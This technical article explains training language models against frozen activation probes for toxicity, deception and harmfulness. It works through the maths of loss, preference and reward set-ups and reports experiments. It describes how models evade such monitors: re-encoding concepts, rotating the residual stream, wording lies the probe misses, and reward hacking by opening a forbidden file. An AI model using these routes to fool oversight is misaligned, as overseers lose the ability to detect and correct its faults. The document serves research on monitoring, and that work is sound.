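# Training Language Models Against Frozen Probes: Changed Behavior or Changed Representations

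## What a frozen probe is and what can happen when a model is trained against it

Training against a frozen probe aims to correct a language model through its internal state instead of through its text alone. A probe is a small classifier that predicts, from the numbers a model computes while it reads or writes, whether a concept such as toxicity or dishonesty is present. Researchers fit the probe first, then train the model to lower the probe's score. The probe is frozen if they leave it unchanged during that training. The model may then behave better, or it may behave much as before but with its internal state or wording changed so that the probe no longer detects the fault. Researchers have investigated which of these happens, and why, in a series of experiments, most of them from 2025 and 2026.

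### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for every token, usually of a thousand or more numbers, and passes it to the next layer. These vectors are the model's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the linear probe as a tool for studying what a network's intermediate layers contain, and found that classes are easier to separate with a flat boundary in deeper layers. The procedure has changed little since. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes it as picking a layer, recording the activation vector there for many inputs, and training a linear classifier to predict a property of the input from the vector.

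That classifier is usually logistic regression. For an activation vector h it gives the score

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The weight vector w has one entry for each entry of h, and w·h multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up the products. The constant b shifts the result, and σ maps it to a number p between 0 and 1, which serves as an estimated probability that the concept is present. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far h lies along it, so moving h at right angles to w doesn't change the score. A simpler method, the difference of means, computes its direction as the average activation of examples with the concept minus the average of examples without it.

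Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, built their probe in a fairly typical way. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, respond to toxic comments from public online discussions, and used a separate text classifier to label each response as toxic or not. They then fitted a logistic regression for each layer on 500 labelled responses and kept the one for layer 20, which did best on validation data.

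A response has many tokens and therefore many activation vectors, which have to be reduced to one score. Wehner and Fritz averaged the vectors over all the generated tokens and applied the probe to the average. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) instead uses only the last token's vector, on the grounds that the model has fully committed to an honest or a deceptive answer by then. Another option is to score every token and keep the highest score.

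The choice between averaging and taking the maximum matters once the score becomes a training target. Take a response of 64 tokens in which four tokens have a raw value w·h + b of 6 and the other sixty have −2. The average raw value is −1.5, which gives a score of 0.18, while the maximum gives 0.998. Averaging can therefore give a low score to a long, bland answer that contains a short bad passage. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the choice between sum, mean and maximum affects how easily a model in training can evade the probe.

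A threshold turns the probe's score into a decision. The default is 0.5, the point where w·h + b equals zero, though Wehner and Fritz chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on 50 further examples. Unlike accuracy, the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ordering, 0.5 means chance, and anything below 0.5 means the probe scores the negative example higher more often than the positive one.

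The two measures can differ sharply. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a study of when reinforcement learning teaches a model to bluff, used a probe fitted before training to distinguish problems with a derivable answer from problems without one. A positive raw score meant "derivable". In ten of the trained models, the average raw score on underivable problems was between +2 and +13, on the wrong side of the cutoff. But derivable problems averaged +22 to +27, so the probe still generally ranked them above underivable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

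### Why anyone would train on the score

The main reason to train against a probe is that some faults are hard to judge from text. A lie and an honest answer can read alike, and a judge who does not know the facts, or what the model internally represents as true, has little basis for telling them apart. If a probe detects dishonesty in the activations, its score can be used as a penalty where no reliable text-based penalty exists.

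Another reason to train against probes is cost. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to retract or correct its own false claims. Checking such claims properly required a large language model with web search, and grading with probes instead was about 90 times cheaper per rewarded correction. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) also worry that an objective defined on outputs rewards answers that look right, and that a capable model might give such answers during training without having learned the intended behavior.

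The objection to all this is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. A probe's score tracks the fault in the model on which researchers fitted it, but training that rewards low scores reinforces any change that lowers the score, even if the fault remains. Some writers advise against ever training on interpretability tools.

The score can enter training at three places.

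The probe's score is added to the loss that training minimizes. Wehner and Fritz used L = L_LM + λ·p(h), where L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting text, p(h) is the probe's score and λ sets how much the score counts. The probe stays fixed, but the gradient passes through it into the model's activations, so training can lower the score of a given text without changing the text.

The score can serve as a preference label by ranking several answers that the model writes to the same prompt (five in Wehner and Fritz's case). The lowest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and the highest-scoring becomes the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model on these pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

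The probe's score can also be used as a reward in reinforcement learning. Policy-gradient methods sample answers from the model and raise the probability of those with above-average reward. GRPO, a common variant, takes the average over a group of answers to the same prompt. The score can be the whole reward or a deduction from a reward for solving some task. If the score is used only as a number attached to a finished answer, it affects which texts the model learns to write, but no gradient passes from the score to the activations. The same is true when the score is used as a label.

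Most of these set-ups also limit how much the model can change. A KL penalty is a training term that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. It constrains the model's outputs directly and its internal representations only indirectly.

### What training can do to the model

The hoped-for outcome is that the model's behavior changes, so that it does the unwanted thing less by a measure independent of the probe. In an example from Fel and colleagues, a model working on a number puzzle was told not to open a file that contained the target number. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to open the file every time. When an internal score for forbidden behavior was subtracted from the reward, the model solved the puzzle honestly and almost never opened the file.

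Re-encoding means that the model still represents and uses the concept, but in a form that the frozen probe does not detect. The literature also calls this evasion, obfuscation or circumvention. Fel and colleagues prefer "circumvention" because "obfuscation" suggests an intent to conceal, and re-encoding requires no such intent. Training makes whatever changes lower the loss. If the fault helps the model with its task and only one direction in activation space is penalized, the concept can move to another direction without hurting task performance.

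With evasive text, the model changes its output, keeping the unwanted behavior but wording it so that the probe's score stays low. For example, if the probe had learned to respond mostly to crude words, the model could write an insult in polite language. The activations may represent everything as they did before, and the probe fails because it wasn't fitted on text like this.

Training can also do general damage. In runs where they kept updating the probe, Libon and colleagues found that much of their models' output in response to harmful requests was disrupted text, such as a repeated sentence or a numbered list with nothing after the numbers. This output is harmless because nobody can use it. Fel and colleagues saw a milder form in long runs, where answers turned into lengthy moralizing or repeated refusals, all with low harmfulness scores. These answers do not count as evasive text, since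 the harmful content is gone, but they are not what the training was meant to produce.

Apart from these outcomes, any fine-tuning may cause some representation drift. This is a change in how the model encodes a concept that comes from training itself, whether or not the training penalizes the probe's score.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two numbers per text, and the probe has w = (2, 0) and b = −1. The layer's state is (1, 1) when the model misbehaves and (0, 0) when it behaves well. The misbehaving state has a raw value of 2·1 + 0·1 − 1 = 1 and a score of σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The benign state has a raw value of −1 and a score of 0.27. A threshold of 0.5 separates the two states, so the AUROC is 1. The second coordinate would separate them equally well, but its weight in the probe is 0.

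Real models have this kind of redundancy. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes on different samples of the same data, and the average cosine similarity between the probes' weight vectors was only 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

Suppose training lowers only the misbehaving state's score, by moving that state from (1, 1) to (0, 1). Its score falls to 0.27, the same as the benign state's, so the AUROC drops to 0.5 and no threshold can separate the two. The second coordinate still marks the misbehavior, and later layers can still use it. A refitted probe, meaning a new probe fitted on the trained model's activations, might have w = (0, 2) and b = −1 and would separate the states with the old scores of 0.73 and 0.27. This is the simplest form of re-encoding. Something very similar happened when Fel and colleagues trained two language models with the gradient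 running through a harmfulness probe. The original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, while refitted probes reached 0.84 to 0.86.

Suppose instead that both states shift by −1 in the first coordinate. The misbehaving state again ends at (0, 1) with a score of 0.27, and the benign state ends at (−1, 0) with a score of 0.05. The 0.5 threshold now flags neither state, but the AUROC is still 1, and lowering the threshold to, say, 0.15 makes the probe classify both correctly again. Libon and colleagues observed this pattern in a model trained against a frozen linear probe. The harmful and benign activations moved together across the fixed boundary and stayed separable, while the model kept complying with harmful requests. Wehner and Fritz suspect something similar in their own runs, because scores fell while toxic and non-toxic examples mostly kept their order.

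In both cases, the misbehaving state ends at the same point with the same score, and only the benign state differs. The probe's scores on misbehaving text alone therefore cannot show whether it needs a new threshold or no longer detects the concept.

Training may also overshoot and reverse the probe's ranking. If the misbehaving state moves to (−1, 1), it scores 0.05, below the benign state, and the AUROC is 0. Fel and colleagues found a partial reversal after 400 updates, when the original probe had an AUROC of 0.30 and tended to rank harmful answers below safe ones.

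In this example, the model's behavior can change without moving either state. The model reaches (0, 0) more often, but if someone feeds it one of its old misbehaving texts, the state is again (1, 1) and the score is again 0.73.

### Four readings that tell the outcomes apart

Several outcomes can produce a low probe score, so the score used for training is on its own weak evidence of which one occurred. Four measurements together narrow down the possibilities.

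An independent judge of behavior assesses what the model writes or does, without using the probe. Libon and colleagues had a language model grade answers on StrongREJECT, a scale of how much usable help an answer gives with a harmful request. Some judges are only partly independent. After training, Wehner and Fritz measured toxicity with the same text classifier that had labelled the examples for their probes, so a blind spot in that classifier could have passed into the probes and also gone unnoticed in the evaluation.

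The frozen probe is still useful on the trained model if one checks its AUROC as well as its scores. This is a live reading, meaning that it uses the activations of the model in training. Running the probe on a fixed set of labelled old texts, as Fel and colleagues did, helps because any change in the scores must then come from the representation. On the model's new answers, the scores can change because of the text, the representation, or both. A held-out probe, fitted before training but kept out of the training signal, can also show whether the damage is limited to the probe the model was trained against.

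A refitted probe shows whether a linear classifier can still detect the concept in the trained model. If it fails, the concept may be gone from that layer, or it may have taken a form that no flat boundary separates. For example, if misbehaving states were at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and benign states at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), no linear probe could separate them, but the product of the two coordinates would be positive for misbehaving states and negative for benign ones. Fel and colleagues therefore grade monitoring in five steps: reuse the old probe, refit a linear one, refit a nonlinear one, look at another layer, and have a different model read the text. The last step doesn't test what the trained model itself still represents.

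Finally, researchers can do a frozen-copy reading, in which they pass the trained model's answers through an unchanged copy of the starting model and apply the frozen probe to the copy's activations. The copy's representation cannot have changed, so a low score has to come from the text. Prasad and colleagues used this method during training by computing rewards from the base model's activations rather than those of the model being trained.

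The table gives the pattern to expect from each outcome in its pure form.

| Outcome | Independent judge | Frozen probe, live reading | Refitted probe | Original model reading the new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior change | Fault rarer | Low scores on new text; old examples still separate | Separates old examples | Low scores |
| Re-encoding | Fault persists | Low scores; AUROC falls, or holds if all states shift together | Separates | High scores |
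| Evasive text | Fault persists | Low scores on new text; old examples still separate | Separates old examples; uncertain on new text | Low scores |
| General damage | Fault rarer, and useful answers rarer too | No fixed pattern | Often weaker | No fixed pattern |

Only the judge's column reliably distinguishes behavior change from evasive text. That is tolerable for toxicity, which a text classifier detects well, but it is a problem for dishonesty, where the probe was used because the text is hard to judge. A well-designed test can partly avoid this problem. Libon and colleagues used MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model's answer under pressure contradicts the answer it gave earlier when asked plainly.

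If the judge counts only faults, general damage to a model can be mistaken for a change in behavior. The usual safeguard is to test the model's abilities as well. Libon and colleagues accepted only versions of their models that kept at least 95% of the original scores in general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following. Even so, much of what those versions wrote in reply to harmful requests was disrupted text. Ability tests on ordinary prompts miss damage that appears only on the prompts targeted in training, so someone also has to read the answers to those prompts.

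A successful refit is also weaker evidence than it looks, since it occurs in nearly every row. It shows that information about the concept is present, but not that the model acts on it. After training, one of Libon and colleagues' models answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a dessert recipe, yet a freshly fitted harmfulness probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". Wehner and Fritz say they cannot tell whether their preference-trained models stopped reasoning in a toxic way or kept the toxic representations and only produced cleaner text.

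Finally, re-encoding is easy to confuse with representation drift. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) treats probes as tied to the geometry of one version of a model, and asks whether frozen probes remain reliable after routine updates unrelated to the probe. A fall in the frozen probe's AUROC can therefore be attributed to the penalty only by comparison with a control run that had the same training without the penalty. Fel and colleagues ran such a control in their harmfulness experiments. The original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.87 without the penalty and fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 with it, so the fall was not ordinary drift.

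## What the training equations predict

Gradient training moves a model's weights in the direction that improves the objective fastest, so a first prediction of what training against a probe will do depends on where the probe's score enters the equations. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a forum post, separates training that differentiates through the probe from training that doesn't, because differentiating through the probe gives strong gradient signals on how to break it. The equations support this distinction, but they don't show that using the probe's score as a reward is safe.

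### The score as a loss term

Take the loss L = L_task + λσ(w·h + b), where h is the activation vector at the probe's layer and L_task is whatever the model is otherwise learning to do. By the chain rule, the gradient of the penalty with respect to h is

λ p(1 − p) w,

where p is the probe's score. Since λ and p(1 − p) are positive numbers, this vector always points along w, and gradient descent pushes h the opposite way. Nothing in the expression refers to what the model wrote, or to whether it was honest.

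In the two-dimensional example, with w = (2, 0) and b = −1, the misbehaving state (1, 1) has p = 0.73, so p(1 − p) is 0.197. With λ = 1, the gradient is about (0.39, 0). The second coordinate marks the misbehavior just as well as the first, but its gradient is zero.

The benign state (0, 0) has a score of 0.27, and since 0.27 × 0.73 is again 0.197, its gradient is the same (0.39, 0). A penalty on all texts therefore starts by moving both states equally, which leaves the AUROC unchanged, so the probe may only need a new threshold. A penalty on misbehaving texts alone lowers the AUROC to the extent that the weights can treat the two kinds of text separately, and the probe may stop working.

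The factor p(1 − p) also makes the gradient depend on the score. It peaks at 0.25 when the score is 0.5 and shrinks toward both ends. At a raw value of 6 it is 0.0025, a hundredth of the peak, so the penalty acts weakly on the texts that the probe flags most confidently. A penalty of −log(1 − p) avoids this because its gradient is p·w, which stays large at high scores. Pooling also affects how the gradient is divided among tokens. Averaging, as Wehner and Fritz did, gives every token an equal share, including tokens outside the toxic passage. Taking the maximum over token scores would send the whole gradient to one token.

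Training changes weights, though, and h moves only as a result. Write J for the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to the model's weights θ. A small step of size η on the penalty changes h by about

−ηλ p(1 − p) J Jᵀ w.

The matrix J Jᵀ can turn the movement of h away from the direction of w but can't reverse it, because w·J Jᵀw is the squared length of Jᵀw, which is never negative. The score on that text therefore falls unless the weights have no influence on it. For a given text, only the layers up to the probe's layer affect h, so the penalty sends no gradient to later layers, which change only through L_task.

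Whether the model behaves differently depends on those later layers. If they produce the misbehavior only from the component of h along w, lowering that component changes the output. If they can get the same information from another direction, the output may not change. When L_task includes misbehaving text that the model has to predict well, it penalizes losing the concept, so re-encoding it is the change that satisfies both terms. Fel and colleagues measured this pattern when they ran the gradient through a harmfulness probe.

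The same algebra roughly predicts how held-out probes will change. Moving h by a distance s against w changes the raw value of another probe, with weights w′, by an amount proportional to w′·w. Wehner and Fritz found an average cosine similarity of 0.25 among their own probes. If two weight vectors have that similarity and the same length, the held-out probe's raw value falls a quarter as far as that of the probe used in training. This applies only to early steps and to movement exactly along w, but it suggests that a loss term damages the probe it uses more than it damages held-out probes.

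### The score as a preference label

For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to the same prompt, the DPO loss is

L_DPO = −log σ(βm), with m = log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)].

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, π₀(y) is the starting model's probability, and β is a constant. Gradient descent on this loss moves the weights along

β σ(−βm) [∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻)],

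where ∇ means the gradient with respect to θ. The probe's weights, its score and the activations it reads are all absent. The probe only chooses which text is preferred. Once it has chosen, a pair with scores of 0.73 and 0.27 produces exactly the same update as it would with scores of 0.51 and 0.49.

The effect of DPO therefore depends on how the two texts differ. If one answer is toxic and the other isn't, and the probe ranks them correctly, the update favors the better behavior. If all the sampled answers are toxic, the one with the mildest wording still becomes y⁺, so y⁺ and y⁻ differ mostly in style. Comparing the lowest and highest scorers out of five makes the label more reliable when the answers differ in toxicity, but if they are all equally toxic, the lowest scorer is the answer on which the probe's error is largest.

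### The score as a reward

Reinforcement learning on sampled text goes back to Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. His REINFORCE algorithms sample an output y, receive a reward r, and change the weights by

Δθ = α(r − c) ∇log π(y),

where α is a step size and c is a baseline that does not depend on the sampled output. Williams proved that with a single step size the average of these updates equals α times the gradient of the expected reward. The reward itself can come from anywhere, since the algorithm never differentiates it.

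*Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) gives a short proof in modern notation. The expected reward is the sum of π(y)R(y) over all answers y. Since ∇π(y) = π(y)∇log π(y), the gradient of the expected reward is the sum of π(y)R(y)∇log π(y). This is the average of R(y)∇log π(y) over answers drawn from π, so it can be estimated from samples. Subtracting the baseline c from the reward does not change this average, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and the terms with c therefore sum to zero.

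This derivation treats R(y) as a number that stays put when the weights change. Williams made the assumption openly: the distribution of rewards for a given input and output must not vary over time. A live reading violates it. If the reward is R_θ(y) = R_task(y) − λσ(w·h_θ(y) + b), then the same text can earn a different reward after every update, because h depends on the weights. The product rule now gives two terms:

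∇E[R_θ(y)] = E[R_θ(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇R_θ(y)].

The extra term is −λE[p(1 − p) Jᵀw]. This is the gradient of the loss penalty again, averaged over sampled answers and with its sign reversed because training maximizes a reward. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2011) covers rewards that depend directly on the parameters, and its corrected estimator adds such a ∇r term. The ordinary REINFORCE estimator omits the term because it treats the score as a constant. With a live reading, it therefore leaves out the part of its objective's gradient that would push activations away from the probe.

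With a frozen-copy reading the extra term is zero, Williams's assumption holds, and the estimator is correct on average.

The estimator can't credit re-encoding because the same weights score every answer in a batch, so any difference in reward between two answers to a prompt must come from their texts. A weight change that stopped the probe from flagging an unchanged lie would raise the reward, but no answer in the batch was sampled from a model with that change, so the batch contains no reward difference that favors it.

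Suppose a group contains two answers, each with a task reward of 1, and the probe scores them 0.73 and 0.27. With λ = 1, subtracting the probe scores leaves total rewards of 0.27 and 0.73. GRPO then subtracts the group average, 0.5, which gives advantages of −0.23 and +0.23. The update makes the first answer less probable and the second more probable, whether the second is honest or is a lie worded in a way that gets a lower probe score.

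The original form of GRPO also divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which here turns them into −1 and +1. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 would give the same advantages. When a group's answers are equally good at the task and equally honest, this division turns small, meaningless differences in the probe's score into full-sized updates.

### Rotations that leave the output unchanged

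The best theoretical argument for preferring a reward to a loss is based on the fact that a transformer can store the same information in many ways. Its layers pass information through the residual stream, a vector that each layer reads and adds to. Most probes read this vector too. Its coordinates are largely arbitrary. If we change every weight matrix that writes to the stream so that it also applies a rotation R to its output, and every matrix that reads from the stream so that it first undoes R, each layer computes what it did before, and the model's output probabilities stay the same for every text.

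*QuaRot* (2024), a paper on running language models at low numerical precision, sketches why normalization doesn't prevent the residual stream from being rotated. RMSNorm, a step that many models apply before each layer, divides the vector by its length, which a rotation doesn't change. *ARO* (2026) states that the whole transformer is exactly invariant if all the matrices that read from or write to the stream rotate together.

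LayerNorm, an older normalization step, subtracts the vector's mean, which treats one direction differently from the rest. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model with LayerNorm has to be rewritten in an equivalent RMSNorm form before its stream can be rotated freely. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. If the gains differ and neighboring weights don't absorb them, only reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs will preserve the function, according to *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026). But training can also adjust the neighboring weights. If a matrix W reads the stream after a diagonal matrix of gains D, changing W to W D R⁻¹ D⁻¹ cancels the rotation R exactly, as long as no gain is zero.

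A quarter turn takes the misbehaving state (1, 1) to (−1, 1), which drops the frozen probe's score from 0.73 to 0.05 although the model's behavior is identical. Penalizing that score in the loss pushes the model toward such a turn from the first training step. Rotating (1, 1) by a small angle ε (in radians) moves it to about (1 − ε, 1 + ε), which lowers the probe's raw value by 2ε and the penalty by about 0.39ε. L_task doesn't change if it depends only on the model's outputs. A stream with 1,000 coordinates has 499,500 independent rotations like this, and many of them lower the penalty without changing L_task.

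The reward update doesn't push the weights along any of these rotations. Yang and Ziyin (2025) show in *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* that, in general, when an objective depends only on a model's outputs, its gradient is at right angles to every direction in weight space that leaves the outputs unchanged. Each plain gradient-descent step is therefore at right angles to those directions too. For REINFORCE, this holds for each answer separately. A rotation leaves log π(y) unchanged for every text y, so ∇log π(y) has no component along the rotation, and multiplying it by an advantage can't create one. The DPO update also consists only of such gradients. With a live reading, only the omitted term could have a component along a rotation.

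The trained model's coordinates can still move. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) reports that weight decay, momentum, random batches and finite step sizes all break the conservation laws that symmetries imply for idealized training. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) adds that symmetries and conserved quantities relate in a more complicated way than earlier work suggested, even in gradient flow, the idealization with infinitely small steps. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales the gradient of each weight separately, so its steps can also have a component along a rotation. These mechanisms can make the representation drift, and the drift may well make the probe less accurate, but none of them includes w, so they don't specifically direct the drift away from the probe.

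A model might also re-encode a single concept, rather than rotate the whole stream, and slightly disturb its outputs in the process. The argument about reward training is weaker in this case, because an update can have a component along the change. But in reward training, w still influences the update only through the scores. For a group of eight answers with 500 tokens each, the probe contributes eight numbers, whereas a loss term applied to each token would contribute a full vector at each of the 4,000 tokens, giving a direction for evading the probe.

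### Rare answers that the probe misses

However, eight numbers per group are enough to select text, and selection can produce evasive text without any gradient through the probe. Steven Byrnes raises this problem in a February 2026 footnote to his post *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. He imagines a system that has an anti-deception probe in its reward and already knows two deceptive plans, one that triggers the probe and one that doesn't. In the design he discusses, training the system's beliefs doesn't create the plan that evades the probe or push toward it. But if the system already has that plan, a reward that penalizes deception only when the probe detects it will favor that plan over the other.

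The text a language model writes also affects its later activations, because the model processes its earlier tokens while producing new ones. An opening phrase can therefore alter the activations for the rest of the answer. If a phrase happens to lower the probe's score on a lie that follows, reinforcement learning can make that phrase more common, because it is part of the model's output. The same can happen when the probe is applied to activations from a frozen copy of the model, because the copy processes the same phrase.

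How much this matters depends first on how common such answers are. Suppose half of a model's answers are dishonest, and the probe flags 99% of the dishonest answers and 1% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 answers, 4,950 honest ones and 50 dishonest ones escape the flag. Starting with an accurate probe is therefore a large advantage, because early in training 99% of the answers it favors are honest.

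*toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a forum post, studies a policy that chooses among a few actions with softmax probabilities, where each action has one adjustable parameter. The gradient of the average reward with respect to action i's parameter is π_i(r_i − r̄), where π_i is the action's probability, r_i is its reward and r̄ is the current average reward. If two actions earn the same above-average reward, the parameter of the more likely one grows faster, which widens the initial gap between them. For example, if honest answers start out 99 times as likely as quietly dishonest ones, their parameter at first grows 99 times as fast. The post suggests that the thinking behind a rewarded behavior may likewise depend on which patterns of thought were common at the start, because rewards generally don't distinguish between them.

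The prediction changes when dishonest answers earn a higher task reward than honest ones. For example, a dishonest answer might earn a task reward of 1 and an honest one 0.5, while the probe gives noisy lies a score of 0.73 and both honest answers and quiet lies 0.27. With λ = 2, the total rewards are −0.46 for a noisy lie, −0.04 for an honest answer and 0.46 for a quiet lie. Training suppresses the noisy lies, but quiet lies still earn 0.5 more than honest answers. Raising λ doesn't change this gap because the probe gives both the same score. Only a better probe or a better task reward can remove it.

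Even if the probe rarely misses a lie, a long run may still reinforce the lies it misses. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is a lie that the probe misses, and training samples 1,024 answers for each of 360 updates, or 368,640 in all. At a constant rate, about 37 missed lies come up. Each could be reinforced, depending on the other answers in its group. With equal task rewards of 1, λ = 1 and the same scores of 0.73 and 0.27, a missed lie among seven lies that the probe caught has an advantage of +0.40, against −0.06 for each of the others. Among seven honest answers with low scores, its advantage is zero, but it becomes positive if the missed lie also does better at the task. Each positive advantage makes similar answers more likely, so the rate doesn't stay at one in 10,000.

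Conversely, reinforcement learning can't select an answer that never appears. *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, another forum post, describes a model whose most probable answer was right 69% of the time before training, while a randomly sampled one was right only 50% of the time. GRPO could learn from the differences in reward between samples, but would have learned nothing if every sample had earned the same reward.

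Using a probe as a reward is safer than using it as a loss in one respect, because training has to find a way around the probe by sampling rather than compute one from the probe's weights. This makes evasion slower and more dependent on what the starting model already does. Experiments are needed to show how long it takes in practice, and a probe that looks safe over a few hundred updates could still fail over many thousands.

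### What a KL penalty adds

A KL penalty limits this kind of search by charging for distance from the starting model. The objective becomes

E[R(y)] − β·KL, where KL is the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over the trained model's own answers.

If the reward stays fixed during training, as with a frozen-copy reading, the best possible policy π(y) is proportional to π₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β). This multiplies each answer's original probability, π₀(y), by a factor that increases with its reward, R(y). The β in the DPO loss has the same function.

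The formula penalizes a shift toward rare answers more heavily than a shift toward common ones. Moving all the model's probability onto answers that made up half of its output incurs a penalty of at least ln 2, or 0.69. If those answers made up one in 10,000, the penalty is at least ln 10,000, or 9.2, about 13 times as much. Because the penalty depends only on how unusual an answer was, it favors honesty if honesty is common in the starting model and quiet lying is rare, and it works against honesty if honest answers are the rare ones.

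When honest answers and quiet lies receive equal rewards, the exponential factor is the same for both, so the optimum keeps them in their original proportion. If the lies receive 0.5 more, their odds against honest answers rise by a factor of exp(0.5/β). Suppose the odds were one to 10,000 at the start and training has eliminated the noisy lies. At β = 0.1, the factor is 148, and quiet lies make up about 1.5% of answers at the optimum. At β = 0.05, it is about 22,000, and they make up 69%. The protection is therefore very sensitive to β, which developers often set for other reasons, such as keeping training stable. With a live reading, the formula no longer applies as it stands, because the reward for a given text can change.

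A KL penalty gives no comparable protection for the representation, since a rotation of the residual stream that preserves the model's outputs adds nothing to the penalty, however large the rotation is. Adding a KL penalty to a probe loss could even make matters worse, because it penalizes changes in behavior, including good ones, but not changes that evade the probe while preserving the outputs.

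### Correlated changes in activations

All of these derivations concern the direction in which an update pushes, and a push on one thing usually moves others. The weights that make a favored answer more probable also compute the activations for every other text. For a text x, a policy-gradient step changes h by approximately

α Σ A_i J(x) ∇log π(y_i),

where A_i is the advantage of answer y_i and J(x) contains the derivatives of h on text x. The component of this change along w may be positive, negative or zero, and the algebra doesn't determine its sign. If a model decides whether to refuse by checking for harmfulness along w, training it to refuse more could sharpen that signal. It could also teach the model to refuse by some other route and let the signal decay. In neither case did the training objective ask for a change in the probe's reading of an old text.

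Such side effects can be large. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with six different losses, without a probe, and tested it on mathematics. The GRPO update stayed in the same basin, roughly a region of weight space that a model can cross without passing through much worse weights. The DPO update lay in an orthogonal subspace, beyond a barrier of higher loss, and they report a collapse in CKA, a measure of how similar two sets of activations are. Neither loss included a probe gradient, so the absence of one is not enough to infer that a representation will stay stable, though these runs tested reasoning and not honesty or toxicity.

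With a live reading, accidental drift can also feed back into the reward. If a training step happens to lower the probe's score on some kind of lie, those lies receive more reward from then on, and later updates make them more common. A frozen-copy reading prevents this feedback, although the trained model's own activations may still drift.

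## Supervised fine-tuning with the probe in the loss

The most direct way to train against a frozen probe is to add its score to the loss during fine-tuning, so that the gradient pushes the activations in the direction opposite the probe's weights. In two experiments, one on toxicity and one on harmful compliance, models trained this way kept most of their bad behavior, and a refitted probe could still detect the concept.

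### A toxicity penalty while training on toxic comments

A developer may want a model to learn the information in an unfiltered scrape of social media without becoming more toxic. Wehner and Fritz simulated this situation by fine-tuning Gemma-3-1B for one pass over 10,000 comments rated as toxic from Civil Comments, a dataset of about two million public comments from online discussions. They used the version of Gemma without alignment training because the instruction-tuned version rarely writes toxic responses.

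The loss has two opposing terms. The language-modeling term rewards the model for predicting toxic comments, while the probe term, with λ = 1, penalizes layer 20 activations that the probe scores as toxic. Because the comments are fixed, the model can lower the penalty only by computing different activations for the same text. Any improvement in its answers must be a side effect of this change. The method assumes that a model whose activations look less toxic will also write less toxic text.

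Two details of the set-up weaken that assumption. Wehner and Fritz fitted the probe on the model's own responses but applied it during training to a different kind of text, comments written by people. They also averaged the activations over all the tokens in a batch before applying the probe. Since the batches contained only toxic comments, the model could reduce the penalty by lowering the probe's scores equally on all text, including harmless text.

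To measure behavior, they had the models respond to 100 toxic comments kept out of training and counted the responses that a text classifier rated toxic. They also tested the probe used in the loss, two held-out probes and two refitted probes.

| Measure | Starting model | Plain fine-tuning | One probe in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic responses | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| AUROC, probe used in the loss | – | 0.974 | 0.942 |
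| AUROC, held-out probes | – | 0.957 | 0.947 |
| AUROC, refitted probes | – | 0.958 | 0.973 |
| Perplexity on toxic comments | – | 33.28 | 33.45 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | – | 34.20 | 33.90 |

The same probe has an AUROC of 0.974 on the model after plain fine-tuning, not on the starting model, so the comparison with 0.942 accounts for representation drift.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. The penalty raised perplexity on toxic comments by only 0.5%, so the model learned to predict them almost as well as it did without the penalty. This could be because the model satisfied the probe term by changing how it represented toxic text, or because the penalty had hardly any effect.

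### Sampling error in the toxicity rates

The penalty lowered the count of toxic responses from 38 in 100 to 35. Wehner and Fritz describe this as a modest improvement, an 8% relative reduction, but it is too small to distinguish from chance. If the two sets of responses are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.38 · 0.62/100 + 0.35 · 0.65/100) ≈ 0.068,

more than twice the difference itself. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 16 percentage points to an increase of 10.

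Testing both models on the same prompts can make the comparison more sensitive, because some prompts provoke toxic answers from any model. But the result is weak evidence even in the best case, where the models differed on exactly three prompts and the model trained with the penalty did better on all three. If the penalty had no effect, three differences would still all fall on the same side one time in four. With independent samples, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size would require about 4,000 prompts per model.

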